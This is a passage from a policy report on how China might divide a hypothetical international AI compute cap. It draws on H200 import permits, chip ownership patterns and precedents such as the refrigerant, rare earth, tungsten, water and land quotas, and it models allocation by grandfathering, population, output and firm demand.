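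The companies also need American permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites United States records of licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked as approved but not shipped. Beijing's permission therefore seems to have been the tighter limit for the H200.

Beijing also has a say in where the chips go. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says that each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, but that most must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they have to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough power to run them.

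A similar process may be starting for another chip. In September, MIIT signaled that it could let some companies buy Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, according to two people Liu cites in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

Import permits for chips are the closest thing China has to direct allocation of compute to firms. Central officials receive requests, compare them with a rough total and approve a number for each company. The method has limits. Reporters have named only a few companies, all very large. Permits also cover only new chips, while a compute quota would have to include chips that companies already own.

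Provinces can influence the result only indirectly. If Inner Mongolia wants H200s in its data centers, it has to persuade an approved company to put them there.

### Scarce Chinese chips

Official influence over Chinese chips is harder to trace. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025, citing unnamed sources, that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, divided its output, to prioritize Huawei. This affects which chip designers can get their products made. It is unclear from the report whether officials also choose which AI companies receive the finished chips.

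The shortage would give officials a reason to ration chips. Tencent's Tang Daosheng told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that he hoped to get many more Chinese chips for the company's cloud business in the second half of the year. But a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill also has to choose among customers for commercial reasons, such as price or a long relationship, so a long wait isn't evidence of government rationing.

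Beijing's influence on demand for chips is clearer. Trivium China, citing Bloomberg, reports that Beijing wants at least 80 percent of the chips in its planned national network of data centers to be Chinese. Such a rule would increase competition for Chinese chips but would not determine who gets them.

### Who owns the chips?

China's official totals for AI computing capacity don't show how much internet companies, telecom carriers and local state firms each own. The available evidence suggests that internet companies and telecom carriers own the most, though none of it measures ownership directly.

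One clue is the market for rented computing. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, estimates that AI computing services in China were worth more than 130 billion yuan in 2025. The leading sellers it lists are three private companies (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and two owned by the central government (China Telecom and China Mobile). None is a local state firm. Sales exclude the chips that companies use for their own products, so they probably understate how much computing power the internet companies have.

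Spending shows the same pattern. China Securities Journal reports that Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, more than three times the 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in AI computing centers that Reuters counted for 2024. That is a large gap for a single company, even allowing for the buildings and ordinary servers in Tencent's figure and any state projects Reuters missed.

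Shanghai's 2026 inspection notice lists 94 computing facilities with at least 800 standard racks. China Telecom runs 16 of them, and China Mobile and China Unicom run six each, so the three carriers together run 30 percent. Many of the others belong to companies that specialize in data centers, such as GDS and VNET. The AI company SenseTime and the computing center of INESA, a city-owned firm, have two each. Tencent and Alibaba each have one facility on this list and one on a shorter list for closer inspection.

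Tencent and Alibaba may still have many chips in Shanghai, because internet companies often rent space in a data center and install their own servers. The operator of a building may own none of the chips inside. The list also includes ordinary data centers, not just AI ones, and Shanghai isn't typical of the country. In a small city in the west, one local state firm could easily own most of the AI chips.

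### Hosting without control

A province can therefore contain many chips that its government neither owns nor directs. The power and land are local, but the company that pays for the chips usually has its head office elsewhere. The cloud company DataCanvas, for example, has set up computing centers in at least eight provinces, from Shandong on the coast to Qinghai in the west, so each provincial government sees only part of its business.

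When regions cooperate, they deliberately place computing power in one region for users in another. Chongqing's plan calls for a cluster of at least 10,000 chips at the shared base in Xinjiang. Chongqing's officials could count that cluster toward their own computing target, while Xinjiang's officials could count it as local capacity.

The telecom carriers China Mobile and China Telecom also run scheduling platforms that, according to CAICT, manage machines owned by others as well as their own. A carrier's software might send a job from Shanghai to a private company's chips in Ningxia, and officials in Ningxia might not know whose job it was.

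Provincial governments have the most power before a data center opens. They can refuse to approve its energy use, and a city can refuse it land. They can also require promises about tax, ownership and construction dates, as Shanghai has done. Once the center is running, they can inspect it or punish a broken promise, but they have no general right to tell the owner which customers to serve.

A provincial compute quota, if ever introduced, would require provinces to have authority over who gets the computing power in data centers that are already running. Inner Mongolia could probably use the energy review to keep new chips out. Taking computing power from China Telecom and giving it to a local start-up would be much harder, because the carrier answers to the central government and its customers may be in Beijing or Shanghai.

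## When Beijing divides other national quotas, do they go to provinces or to firms?

Beijing gives some national quotas to provinces and others directly to firms. The quotas for refrigerant gases, rare earths, tungsten, Yellow River water, and construction land include both kinds. In each case the central government starts from a fixed total and has to decide who gets the first share, as it would under a national compute cap.

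| Quota | Who sets the total | Who gets the first share | Main basis for the shares | Can holders trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerant gases | Environment ministry, within treaty limits | Companies | Past production and use | Only through changes the ministry approves |
| Rare earths | MIIT and the natural resources ministry | Companies (provinces until at least 2018) | The ministries' judgment | No provision for it, but mergers combine quotas |
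| Tungsten | Natural resources ministry | Provinces | Earlier quotas and the size of deposits | No provision for it |
| Yellow River water | Central government | Provinces | Volumes fixed in 1987 | Yes, but trades between provinces are rare |
| Construction land | Central government | Provinces, then cities | Local demand until 2003, then help for inland regions | Only in limited schemes |

### Refrigerant gases

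The refrigerant quotas are the closest precedent because they divide a limit that China accepted in a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, including the HCFCs in older air conditioners. Its Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which replaced many of those gases. HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The treaty limits each country to a shrinking percentage of a baseline based on its production and use in earlier years.

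According to the Chinese government's national plan for meeting the Montreal Protocol, *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）*, China's baseline for HCFC production is 29,100 tonnes, weighted by how much ozone each gas destroys. Production had to be 67.5 percent below that baseline in 2025 and must be 97.5 percent below it in 2030. The first HFC cut, of 10 percent, is due in 2029.

The environment ministry divides each year's HCFC production quota among named producers. For 2026 it set the total at 151,411 tonnes, down from 163,573 in 2025, according to CHEAA, the trade association for household appliance makers. About 96 percent of that is HCFC-22, which technicians mainly use to service old air conditioners. Most of the cuts are still to come, because the 2030 limit allows only about 13,000 tonnes of HCFC-22.

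The total for HFCs rose slightly in 2026, to 797,845 tonnes. The ministry could allow this because the treaty limits are based on the gases' warming effect, not their weight. A tonne of HFC-143a counts as much as 6.6 tonnes of HFC-32, so cutting HFC-143a by 1,255 tonnes made room for a much larger weight of gases with less warming effect. A compute cap would need similar exchange rates between different kinds of chips, which would depend partly on the choice of number format.

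Producers apply directly to the ministry by October 31 for the next year's quota. ChemRadar's *China Introduces New Regulations* (2026) lists what a first-time applicant must submit, including environmental approvals and details of its equipment, technical staff and past production. When HFC quotas began in 2024, the ministry based them largely on each producer's output from 2020 to 2022. This method, called grandfathering, gives out quotas in proportion to what each holder had on a base date.

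Some users need quotas too. A factory must apply to the ministry if it uses at least 100 tonnes of HCFCs a year and has verified records of its use in 2009 and 2010. Most smaller users only have to register with their city's environment office.

Provincial and city offices do much of the work in this system but hold no quota. *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*, from the American environmental group IGSD, describes how the ministry divided the tasks in a circular of February 2026. City offices register sellers, most users, and companies that repair or scrap equipment. Provincial offices register companies that recover, recycle or destroy the gases. Producers, sellers and users report their figures every quarter through a national database, so the ministry doesn't need provincial totals to know what each company has done.

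Provincial offices also coordinate enforcement, while city offices check proposed projects and report violations. A provincial governor who wants more refrigerant production can therefore help a local company with its application, but has no share of the quota to give it.

Producers can trade quotas only indirectly, by asking the ministry to raise or lower their quotas during the year. A company without a quota can get its first one the same way. The ministry has to approve every change, so it can stop a transfer that would concentrate production in a few companies.

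The quotas have also brought problems. CHEAA reports that HFC prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, which increased costs for appliance makers. It thinks the ministry raised some 2026 quotas to ease the shortage. Illegal production is a more serious concern. In its plan, the Chinese government calls for tighter enforcement in seven provinces with high production or use, including Shandong, Zhejiang and Guangdong.

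China's caps also have a large exemption for gases that factories turn into other chemicals, because very little of the gas should then reach the air. But HCFC-22 made as a raw material is the same substance as HCFC-22 made for air conditioners, so a dishonest seller could divert it. The ministry therefore requires producers that sell certain gases as raw materials to have quotas, even though there is no national ceiling on that use. A compute cap that exempted weather forecasting or medical research would create the same difficulty, since the exempt chips could also train AI models.

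### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as electric vehicles and wind turbines. China mines and processes most of the world's supply, and it sets quotas on its own output although no treaty requires it to. Beijing used to give these quotas to provinces and now gives them to companies, so they are the best case for studying why it might prefer one or the other.

In April 2018 the natural resources ministry and MIIT still sent the mining quotas to provincial departments, according to the official notice reproduced in Asian Metal's *MNR and MIIT release announcement about China's first batch of rare earth* (2018). The first batch for that year was 73,500 tonnes. Provinces had to divide their shares among cities, counties and companies and report the result to the ministries within 30 days. County officials then signed a letter of responsibility with each mining company.

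By 2020 the two ministries were giving the quotas to six state-owned groups instead. SMM's *Circular of the Ministry of Natural Resources of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, a metals information company's translation of that year's notice, sets the first batch at 66,000 tonnes for mining and 63,500 tonnes for smelting and separation. Each group had 20 working days to divide its quota among its subsidiaries. It first negotiated with officials in the provinces where they operated, who could argue for a local mine but did not decide the division.

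Trade press accounts of the change differ. Argus' *China allocates 1H RE quotas to six large groups* (2020) states that the 2020 quotas went to provinces, which passed them on to companies, but this was probably the older procedure. The official notice is better evidence, and the company figures in the Argus article add up to the full 66,000 tonnes. The official notices place the change between April 2018 and the first batch of 2020.

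The 2018 notice told provinces to report how much quota each of the six groups' mines had received, so the groups already existed by then. For some time, then, Beijing had a short list of companies and still sent the mining quotas through the provinces.

The ministries departed from firms' existing shares when they raised the quota for light rare earths in 2020. According to Argus, the first-batch quota grew by 6,000 tonnes from 2019. Northern Rare Earth, by far the largest producer, would have received about 4,100 tonnes of the increase under existing shares, but it got 750, while the smaller Southern Rare Earth got 4,000. Within the groups, the 2020 notice favored subsidiaries with advanced technology and good environmental protection, and it barred separation plants with a capacity below 2,000 tonnes a year.

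Mergers then reduced the six groups to two. Fastmarkets' *China issues first batch of rare earths quotas for 2024* (2024) reports that Northern Rare Earth received 94,580 tonnes of that batch's mining quota and China Rare Earth Group the other 40,420. China Rare Earth Group took over Guangdong Rare Earth's quota after that company's owner agreed to transfer it, and Xiamen Tungsten's after an agreement to set up joint ventures. The official notices don't provide for selling quotas, but a group could get more by absorbing a competitor.

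Measures issued in August 2025 keep the quotas with companies and make the list of holders more formal. Only companies chosen by MIIT and the natural resources ministry may produce rare earths, Xu (2025) reports in *China Issues New Rules to Tighten Rare Earth Management*. Producers must record where their products go and upload the data every month. A company that breaks the rules may get a smaller quota, according to a legal summary in UNEP's *Interim Measures for the Total Control and Management of Rare Earth Mining*. Local authorities help enforce the measures.

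But a province can still influence how a company uses its quota if the province controls the company. Northern Rare Earth belongs to the steelmaker Baogang, which the Inner Mongolian government controls. Inner Mongolia no longer divides a rare earth quota among mines, but a company it controls held 70 percent of the first mining batch in 2024. Its officials have influence over that company's use of the quota that they wouldn't have over a private company from Hangzhou.

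Illegal mining seems to have continued after the move to company quotas. The 2020 notice banned the six groups from buying or processing illegally mined ore, which suggests that some was still being sold. Companies could also legally get around the limit by using imported raw materials, until the 2025 measures brought those into the quota system.

Central officials can also misjudge the market. In 2023 they issued three batches of quotas for the first time, while demand was weak. Between October 2023 and the start of February 2024, the price of the main oxide for magnets fell by about a fifth, and Fastmarkets lists the larger quotas among the causes.

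### Tungsten

Beijing still distributes the quota for tungsten, a hard metal used in cutting tools, through the provinces. Tungsten is a good comparison with rare earths because the same ministry controls the mining of both and once divided their quotas in the same way. The 2018 notice covered both and set a first batch of 63,900 tonnes of tungsten concentrate. The ministry calculated that batch as 70 percent of the 2017 quota, so past quotas mattered.

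By September 2023, the natural resources ministry was dividing the quotas for the two metals differently. In a notice that month, which SMM also translated, it divided 111,000 tonnes of tungsten concentrate among provinces and gave them ten working days to pass their shares on. It told the rare earth groups in the same notice to divide their own quotas among their mines and report to the provinces afterward.

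Provinces were still dividing the tungsten quota in 2025 and 2026. Guangdong's first-batch quota fell from 2,350 tonnes in 2025 to 2,110 in 2026, according to SMM's *Guangdong's First Batch of Tungsten Ore Quota for 2026 at 2,110 mt* (2026). Heilongjiang had no quota in the first batch of 2025 and 100 tonnes a year later. SMM's *In 2026, Heilongjiang Province's First Batch of Tungsten Ore Quotas, 100 mt* (2026) reports that the province gave all of it to one company, for an iron mine that also contains tungsten. The ministry could easily have named that company itself, but it went through the province.

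The main weakness is unreported output. The 2023 notice required city and county officials to work with tax and industry departments to find mines that were hiding production. Those officials may not be keen to look, since a mine that exceeds its quota employs more people and may pay more tax.

The quotas also leave out some output. If a mine for another metal contains a small tungsten deposit, the owner gets no tungsten quota and only has to report what it produces. This saves officials work, but it means the 111,000 tonnes doesn't cap all of China's tungsten production.

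### Yellow River water

The Yellow River Protection Law names nine provinces with land in the river's basin, from Qinghai in the west to Shandong on the coast. In 1987 the central government gave each province a yearly volume of water. Provinces then had to manage the demands of farms, factories and cities within their shares.

The plan was based on an estimated flow of 58 billion cubic meters a year. The provincial quotas add up to 37 billion, according to Land Portal's *Water policy, management, and institutions*, so the plan left more than a third of the expected flow in the river. But Circle of Blue's *Water allocations for the Yellow River Basin's nine provinces* reports that the flow fell below 45 billion cubic meters in 2003. In a year like that, provinces taking their full shares would use more than 80 percent of the flow.

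Central officials also went more than a decade without enforcing the shares. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Can water allocation in the Yellow River basin be improved?*, explain that the government began enforcing them in 1999, under rules for managing the flow of the whole river. Enforcement ended more than two decades in which the lower river repeatedly dried up before reaching the sea.

The provincial shares may even have increased water use at first. Song, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effects of institutional shifts on water governance in the Yellow River Basin*, estimated the effect with differenced synthetic control. Researchers using this method weight places that a policy didn't affect so that, together, they follow the same trend as the affected region before the policy began. The weighted combination is their estimate of what would have happened without the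 policy. The method is called "differenced" because they compare changes over time, so the two sides don't need to start at the same level of water use.

By this estimate, the 1987 shares raised water use in the basin by 5.75 percent, and the basin-wide rules adopted in 1998 lowered it. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to the structure of the 1987 plan, which encouraged provinces to compete for water. They attribute the later improvement to an authority that covered the whole basin and to better connections between the parties.

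An upstream province that saved water in 1990 would have left more for its neighbors, with no assurance that they would save too. A large share on paper could also have helped a province justify a new irrigation canal. These are plausible explanations for the competition, but the estimate depends on finding a combination of other places that would have developed like the basin, which is harder for the late 1980s because the economy was changing rapidly. The difference between the effects of the 1987 and 1998 policies is more convincing than the exact figure of 5.75 percent.

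Provinces also reacted differently to the quotas. In a computer simulation of the basin's water users by Song, Wang and Fu (2023), *Institutional impacts on the evolution of the Yellow River, China*, some areas tended to ignore the limits while other provinces started to save water. A basin-wide average can hide the fact that a few provinces are doing most of the saving.

Trading might help a province that needs more water than its share. The water ministry's 2016 trading rules allow local governments to sell each other the unused part of their regional quotas if they share a river basin or can move water between basins. Companies and farmers can trade their own rights under separate provisions.

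Provinces have made little use of this. *Deal helps end Dazhou's water scarcity* (Tan and Deng, 2025) describes an agreement between districts in Sichuan and Chongqing, far south of the Yellow River, as China's first such trade across a provincial border. The agreement came nine years after the rules. The buyer, Dachuan district in Sichuan, had been close to its water limit for several years and now receives water from about 100 kilometers away.

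Shen, Ali and Chen (2020), in *Water rights system in the Yellow River Basin*, found that water plans were inflexible, users had little choice, and there was no real market for trades. Officials had learned to enforce the quotas but still had trouble moving water to where people needed it most.

### Construction land

China's quotas for construction land limit how much rural land cities can convert to urban land each year as they expand. They are meant to protect farmland, and hence the food supply. The central government divides the total among provinces, which divide their shares among prefectures, each made up of a city and its surrounding counties. The state owns all urban land, and local governments sell companies the right to use it.

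Until 2003, a prefecture's quota depended mainly on its demand for land, so fast-growing coastal cities received large quotas. The new leadership of Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao shifted quotas toward poorer inland regions to narrow the gap with the coast. The inland share of newly developed urban land rose from less than 30 percent in 2003 to 60 percent in 2015.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Place-Based Land Policy and Spatial Misallocation*, measured the effects of this policy. They first compared how the average productivity of firms changed in eastern and inland prefectures after 2003. The gap narrowed by 5 to 7 percent, but inland firms didn't become significantly more productive. It narrowed mainly because eastern firms were less productive than they otherwise would have been. Land and housing in the east became more expensive relative to inland areas, and fewer people moved to the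 east.

The researchers then built an economic model of 225 prefectures to estimate the loss for the whole country. In the model, a smaller land quota hurts a productive city because companies have less space, higher housing costs keep workers away, and the smaller population reduces what firms gain from being near each other. The researchers kept the national total of land unchanged but divided it by the pre-2003 method.

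National output would have been 1.1 percent higher in 2005 and 1.8 percent higher in 2010. China's GDP was about 41 trillion yuan in 2010, so the loss that year was roughly 700 billion yuan. Workers from poorer areas would have earned 1.6 percent more in 2010, because more of them could have moved to cities with better wages. A policy designed to help poor regions therefore seems to have lowered the incomes of many people from those regions.

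These figures depend on the model, especially on how much firms gain from clustering, so the direction of the result is more credible than its exact size. Eastern provinces used nearly all the land their quotas allowed, while land use inland took about two years to start catching up with the larger quotas there. Xiao and Zhao (2015), in *Fixing China's Distorted Urban Land Quota System*, found a similar mismatch within the urban land market, with land lying idle and many cities holding unused quotas while land for development was short.

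Steering the quotas inland caused only part of the loss. Fang, Han and colleagues estimate that output in 2010 would have been 7.9 percent higher if the government had removed land quotas altogether. But that estimate doesn't count the value of the farmland the quotas exist to protect. The 1.8 percent figure is more useful to a government that wants to keep a limit.

They would rather the government gave productive cities the land, taxed part of the gain and sent the money to poorer regions. Trading quotas could do something similar. Chongqing has run a market in land quotas since 2008, and in 2018 the central government started a scheme to move some surplus quotas from poor areas to richer provinces at prices it set. These schemes cover only part of the land that cities want.

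### Why do some quotas bypass the provinces?

The number of companies explains the pattern fairly well. Few companies produce refrigerant gases, and even fewer now produce rare earths. Tungsten mines are spread over at least 17 provinces, and Beijing could not give a water quota to every farmer along the Yellow River. The refrigerant rules follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The ministry gives quotas to producers and some large users, while most other users register with their city.

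The number of companies doesn't fully explain the choice, though. Rare earth quotas went through provinces even when there were only six groups, and Heilongjiang's tungsten quota went through the province to reach a single mine. The government can also reduce the number of companies. It cut the rare earth industry to two groups and then made it illegal for anyone else to produce, and a ministry that badly wants to deal with companies can do the same.

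Whether a resource can move may explain why Beijing divides some quotas among provinces, but it doesn't explain why the ministries treated tungsten and rare earths differently. Both lie in the ground, yet only tungsten quotas still go to provinces. The explanation does fit land and mostly fits water, whereas a chemical company can build its next plant in another province. Mobility may also affect how well a quota works.

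A treaty might also lead Beijing to give quotas to companies, because it would have to answer to other countries for the national total. The refrigerant quotas fit this explanation, but they are the only ones of the five that come from a treaty. Rare earth quotas moved to companies without one, and Beijing has pursued its international climate pledges partly through energy targets for provinces. A treaty does give Beijing a reason to want reliable figures from companies, but it can collect those whether or not provinces hold the quotas.

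State ownership is the weakest of the four explanations. It fits the rare earth groups, which are state-owned and so presumably easier to give orders to. But the ministry also gives quotas directly to refrigerant producers, and these include private companies such as Zhejiang Sanmei as well as state-controlled ones such as Zhejiang Juhua. Xiamen Tungsten, which is state-controlled, is stronger evidence against it. In 2020 the ministries gave the company a rare earth quota directly, while the tungsten quotas for its mines came under provincial shares, even though its ownership was the same in both cases.

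A combination of factors probably best explains the choice. Beijing tends to give quotas to companies when it can list every eligible company and wants to control the industry closely. It tends to give them to provinces when there are too many users to list, or when local governments already decide who may use the resource. For instance, cities sell the rights to urban land, so a property developer that received a land quota directly could not use it until a city sold the developer a site.

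Five cases are too few to prove this, and habit may matter too. Tungsten quotas may have stayed with the provinces because nobody had a strong reason to change the procedure.

### Where AI computing power would fit

Under a national compute cap, Beijing could easily list the largest holders, as its import permits for Nvidia's H200 chips show, but not every university, hospital and small firm. As a compromise, it could follow the model of its refrigerant rules, setting quotas for large holders centrally and having the rest register locally, though even small users would have to count toward the national total.

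Beijing was able to merge six rare earth mining groups because they produced much the same thing. It looks less likely to merge AI developers, because it has good reasons to keep several of them competing. It could instead require a license for anyone who owns more than a certain number of chips, which would give it a list of holders.

Computing power is also more mobile than land or ore. Trucks can carry chips from Zhejiang to Inner Mongolia in a couple of days, and users in Zhejiang can then rent them remotely. A provincial share would control where the machines were, as a land quota controls where a factory stands, but not who benefited from them. If Beijing steered compute quotas toward poorer provinces, the damage might be smaller than with land, because developers could stay in Hangzhou or Shenzhen. They would still lose out if officials in the poorer provinces reserved the computing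 for local firms.

China would need reliable national figures under the treaty, as it does under the Montreal Protocol. A central ministry could collect the data for a register like the one in the MIRI draft directly from chip owners. The need for national figures would favor a national database, but Beijing could have one and still let provinces divide the quota.

Beijing could give compute quotas directly to both private and state-owned firms, as it already does with refrigerant quotas. But state ownership could blur the difference between allocating to firms and allocating to provinces. If a ministry gave a quota to a local state firm, the province or city that owned the firm could try to direct the computing toward companies it wanted to help, much as Inner Mongolia can influence Northern Rare Earth.

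All five quotas limit something that happens each year, such as producing gas, mining ore, taking water from a river or converting farmland, whereas a cap on the chips in a country would also cover those that companies had already bought. If the cap were below the existing total, Beijing would have to tell some owners to switch off or give up chips. If it were higher, officials could leave existing chips alone and divide only the room for new ones, which would be much closer to what they already do with land.

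## How could a national compute cap be divided among provinces, and what would each rule reward?

Suppose an international agreement limited China to 2,000 EFLOPS of AI computing power, and the central government allocated it through the provinces. The limit is invented. China had 2,450 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, according to Li and Yuan (2026) in *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths*, so owners would have to switch off nearly a fifth of it.

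The central government could use many formulas, but most would build on one of the four measures below. In each case, a province's quota is the national compute cap (C) multiplied by the province's share of the national total for that measure.

| Rule | Province's quota | What officials would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | C × k ÷ K | AI computing capacity in the province (k) and the country (K) on a base date |
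| Population | C × n ÷ N | Residents of the province (n) and the country (N) |
| Economic output | C × y ÷ Y | GDP of the province (y) and the country (Y) |
| Demand from resident firms | C × d ÷ D | Computing used by firms with head offices in the province (d) and by all Chinese firms (D), wherever the chips are |

### Dividing 2,000 EFLOPS

Hebei, the province surrounding Beijing, has more AI computing capacity than any other province. Hebei Daily (2026) puts it at 556 EFLOPS in June. It also reports that Hebei, Beijing and Tianjin together have 30 percent of the national total, which implies that the two cities have about 100 EFLOPS between them.

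Two poor provinces, Guizhou and Gansu, also have a lot of computing power. Guizhou had more than 150 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, over 90 percent of it for AI, according to China Daily (2026). In Gansu, the Qingyang cluster alone had passed 100 EFLOPS by then. Jiangsu is far richer but had only 65.5 EFLOPS for AI, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

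The table shows these places' shares under three of the rules. The capacity shares use the national total for the same date. That total was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026. The population and output shares, which change slowly, come from official 2024 figures.

| Place | AI capacity (EFLOPS) | Share of national capacity | Quota by grandfathering | Quota by population | Quota by output |
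|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei | 556 (June 2026) | 25.5% | 509 | 105 | 70 |
| Inner Mongolia | 326 (July 2026) | 13.3% | 266 | 34 | 39 |
| Guizhou | 135 (end of 2025) | 8.5% | 170 | 55 | 34 |
| Gansu (capacity of Qingyang only) | 100 (end of 2025) | 6.3% | 126 | 35 | 19 |
| Beijing and Tianjin | about 100 (June 2026) | 4.6% | 92 | 50 | 101 |
| Jiangsu | 66 (end of 2025) | 4.1% | 82 | 121 | 203 |
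| Guangdong | unclear | unclear | unclear | 182 | 210 |

Inner Mongolia would get nearly eight times as much by grandfathering as by population, but its grandfathered quota depends on the date used to measure existing compute. Trivium China reported in May that the region's 277 EFLOPS were roughly 17 percent of the national total, which would mean a quota of about 340 EFLOPS. That percentage matches the national total at the end of 2025. By March the total was 1,882 EFLOPS, and the region's 277 were less than 15 percent of it. The July figures would give Inner Mongolia a quota about 75 EFLOPS smaller than the one based on Trivium China's percentage.

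The national totals may not all count the same things. Capacity apparently grew by 265 EFLOPS in July alone, almost as much as in the whole second quarter. Several huge centers may have opened that month, but the figures also come from different agencies. The July figure is from the National Data Administration, while Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) attributes the March figure to a vice minister of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. If quotas depended on these statistics, provinces would argue over the definitions.

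Grandfathering would disrupt existing users least, because every province would have to switch off the same proportion of its computing power and could start with idle machines. It would also reward the provinces that built the most, whether or not anyone needed what they built. An idle data center with old chips would earn its province as much quota per EFLOPS as a fully used one.

Population is much harder to manipulate, and many people would find equal shares per person fair. But the rule ignores where the chips are. Inner Mongolia would have to switch off nine-tenths of its computing power, while Henan, with 98 million people, would get 139 EFLOPS even if it lacked the machines or customers to use them. Owners could move their chips to Henan, but they would lose the cheap wind power that had attracted them to Inner Mongolia.

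Dividing the cap by economic output would favor the coast. Guangdong and Jiangsu would together get a fifth of it. Guangdong would do better under grandfathering only if it had more than about 257 EFLOPS of the July total, and its published targets for 2028 and 2030 don't show whether it does. Jiangsu narrowed Guangdong's lead in output again in early 2026, according to 北大汇丰智库 (2026), a think tank at Peking University's business school in Shenzhen.

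An output rule would give officials a reason to inflate GDP, which some have done before. In 2018 Inner Mongolia admitted that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 didn't exist. But the extra reward would be small. If Guangdong overstated its GDP by 1 percent, or about 140 billion yuan, it would gain about 2 EFLOPS of quota. The National Bureau of Statistics has also calculated provincial GDP itself since 2019, which makes cheating harder.

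Demand from resident firms is the hardest of the four to measure, since one company may use chips in many provinces. Li and Yuan report that more than 60 percent of Inner Mongolia's computing capacity goes to the city of Beijing. That is about 196 EFLOPS, or 8 percent of the July total. Under a demand rule, that share would give the city a quota of about 160 EFLOPS, before officials counted any chips its firms use elsewhere. The city would get 31 EFLOPS by population and 74 by output.

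This rule would favor the places where AI developers are headquartered. Beijing Daily (2026) names Kimi and Doubao among the leading models from the capital, and DeepSeek and Qwen among those from the Yangtze River Delta. Provinces would have a strong reason to pay such companies to move their registration. If officials relied on companies' requests, the companies would also have a reason to exaggerate. The H200 permits suggest the scale of this problem. Companies asked for more than twice as many chips as the central government was reportedly ready to approve, although some may have needed them.

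### Room for a large cluster

An even split of the 2,000 EFLOPS would give each of the 31 provincial-level units about 65 EFLOPS, too little to host a cluster of 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910C AI chips. Such a cluster would need close to 80 EFLOPS of quota. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that a Huawei system with 384 of these chips performs about 300 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip.

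Under any rule, a province can fit the cluster within its quota only if its share of the cap is at least the cluster's speed divided by the cap, which here is 78 ÷ 2,000, or 3.9 percent. If the cap were divided by population, ten provinces would qualify, though Hubei would have only about 5 EFLOPS left for all its other users. With a cap of 1,000 EFLOPS, the minimum share would double and only Guangdong would be populous enough. If the cap were divided by economic output, the city of Beijing would fall just short even at 2,000 EFLOPS, despite having several of the country's best AI developers.

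Clusters of this size already exist. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by early 2025. In July 2026, the NDRC announced that China's first 100,000-chip cluster made entirely of domestic chips was in use, according to 人民网's *截至6月底全国智能算力规模达到去年同期2.8倍* (2026).

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the site, near Hohhot, was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and sales figures to work out which chips were inside. The estimated total is about 80 EFLOPS in the 16-bit format of China's official totals, though the true figure could plausibly be less than half as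 large or 75 percent larger.

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet under an even split, it would need more than a whole province's quota. A population-based quota would give Inner Mongolia 34 EFLOPS, enough to run about two-fifths of Horinger if nobody else in the region used any AI chips. Grandfathering would give the region 266 EFLOPS, of which Horinger would use 30 percent.

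How much quota a cluster needs depends on the speed of its chips as well as their number. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) describes a 1,024-chip system whose figures suggest that the newer Ascend 950 performs about 1 PFLOPS in an 8-bit format. If the chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, as many AI chips are, 100,000 of them would need only about 50 EFLOPS. An even split would leave room for that cluster, though the cluster would also be less powerful.

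DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of a version of this chip for a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). On the same assumptions, these chips would need about 80 EFLOPS of quota, more than twice what the region would get by population. But DeepSeek plans to use them to answer users' requests, not to train models. Most requests need only a small group of chips, so DeepSeek could spread that work over several provinces at some extra cost, while a large training run is much harder to divide.

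Most organizations need far less. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C chips would use about 8 EFLOPS and fit within every province's population-based quota except Tibet's. The minimum size is therefore a problem mainly for the few companies that train the largest models.

### Building before the base date

Under grandfathering, provinces would gain from installing as many chips as possible before the base date. If one province added x EFLOPS while the others added nothing, its quota would be C × (k + x) ÷ (K + x). Inner Mongolia could raise its quota from 266 to 334 EFLOPS by adding 100 EFLOPS to the 326 it had in July. A province that started with no chips would get a quota of 78 EFLOPS by adding the same amount. In both cases, the other provinces' combined quota would fall by as much as the builder's rose.

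If every province doubled its capacity, no province's quota would change, and owners could run only about 41 percent of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion, or about $80 million per EFLOPS. At that price, the doubling would cost the country almost $200 billion.

No source shows that provinces expect a compute cap today, though some local state firms are making a similar bet by building now in the hope of gaining an "admission ticket" to the national dispatching system.

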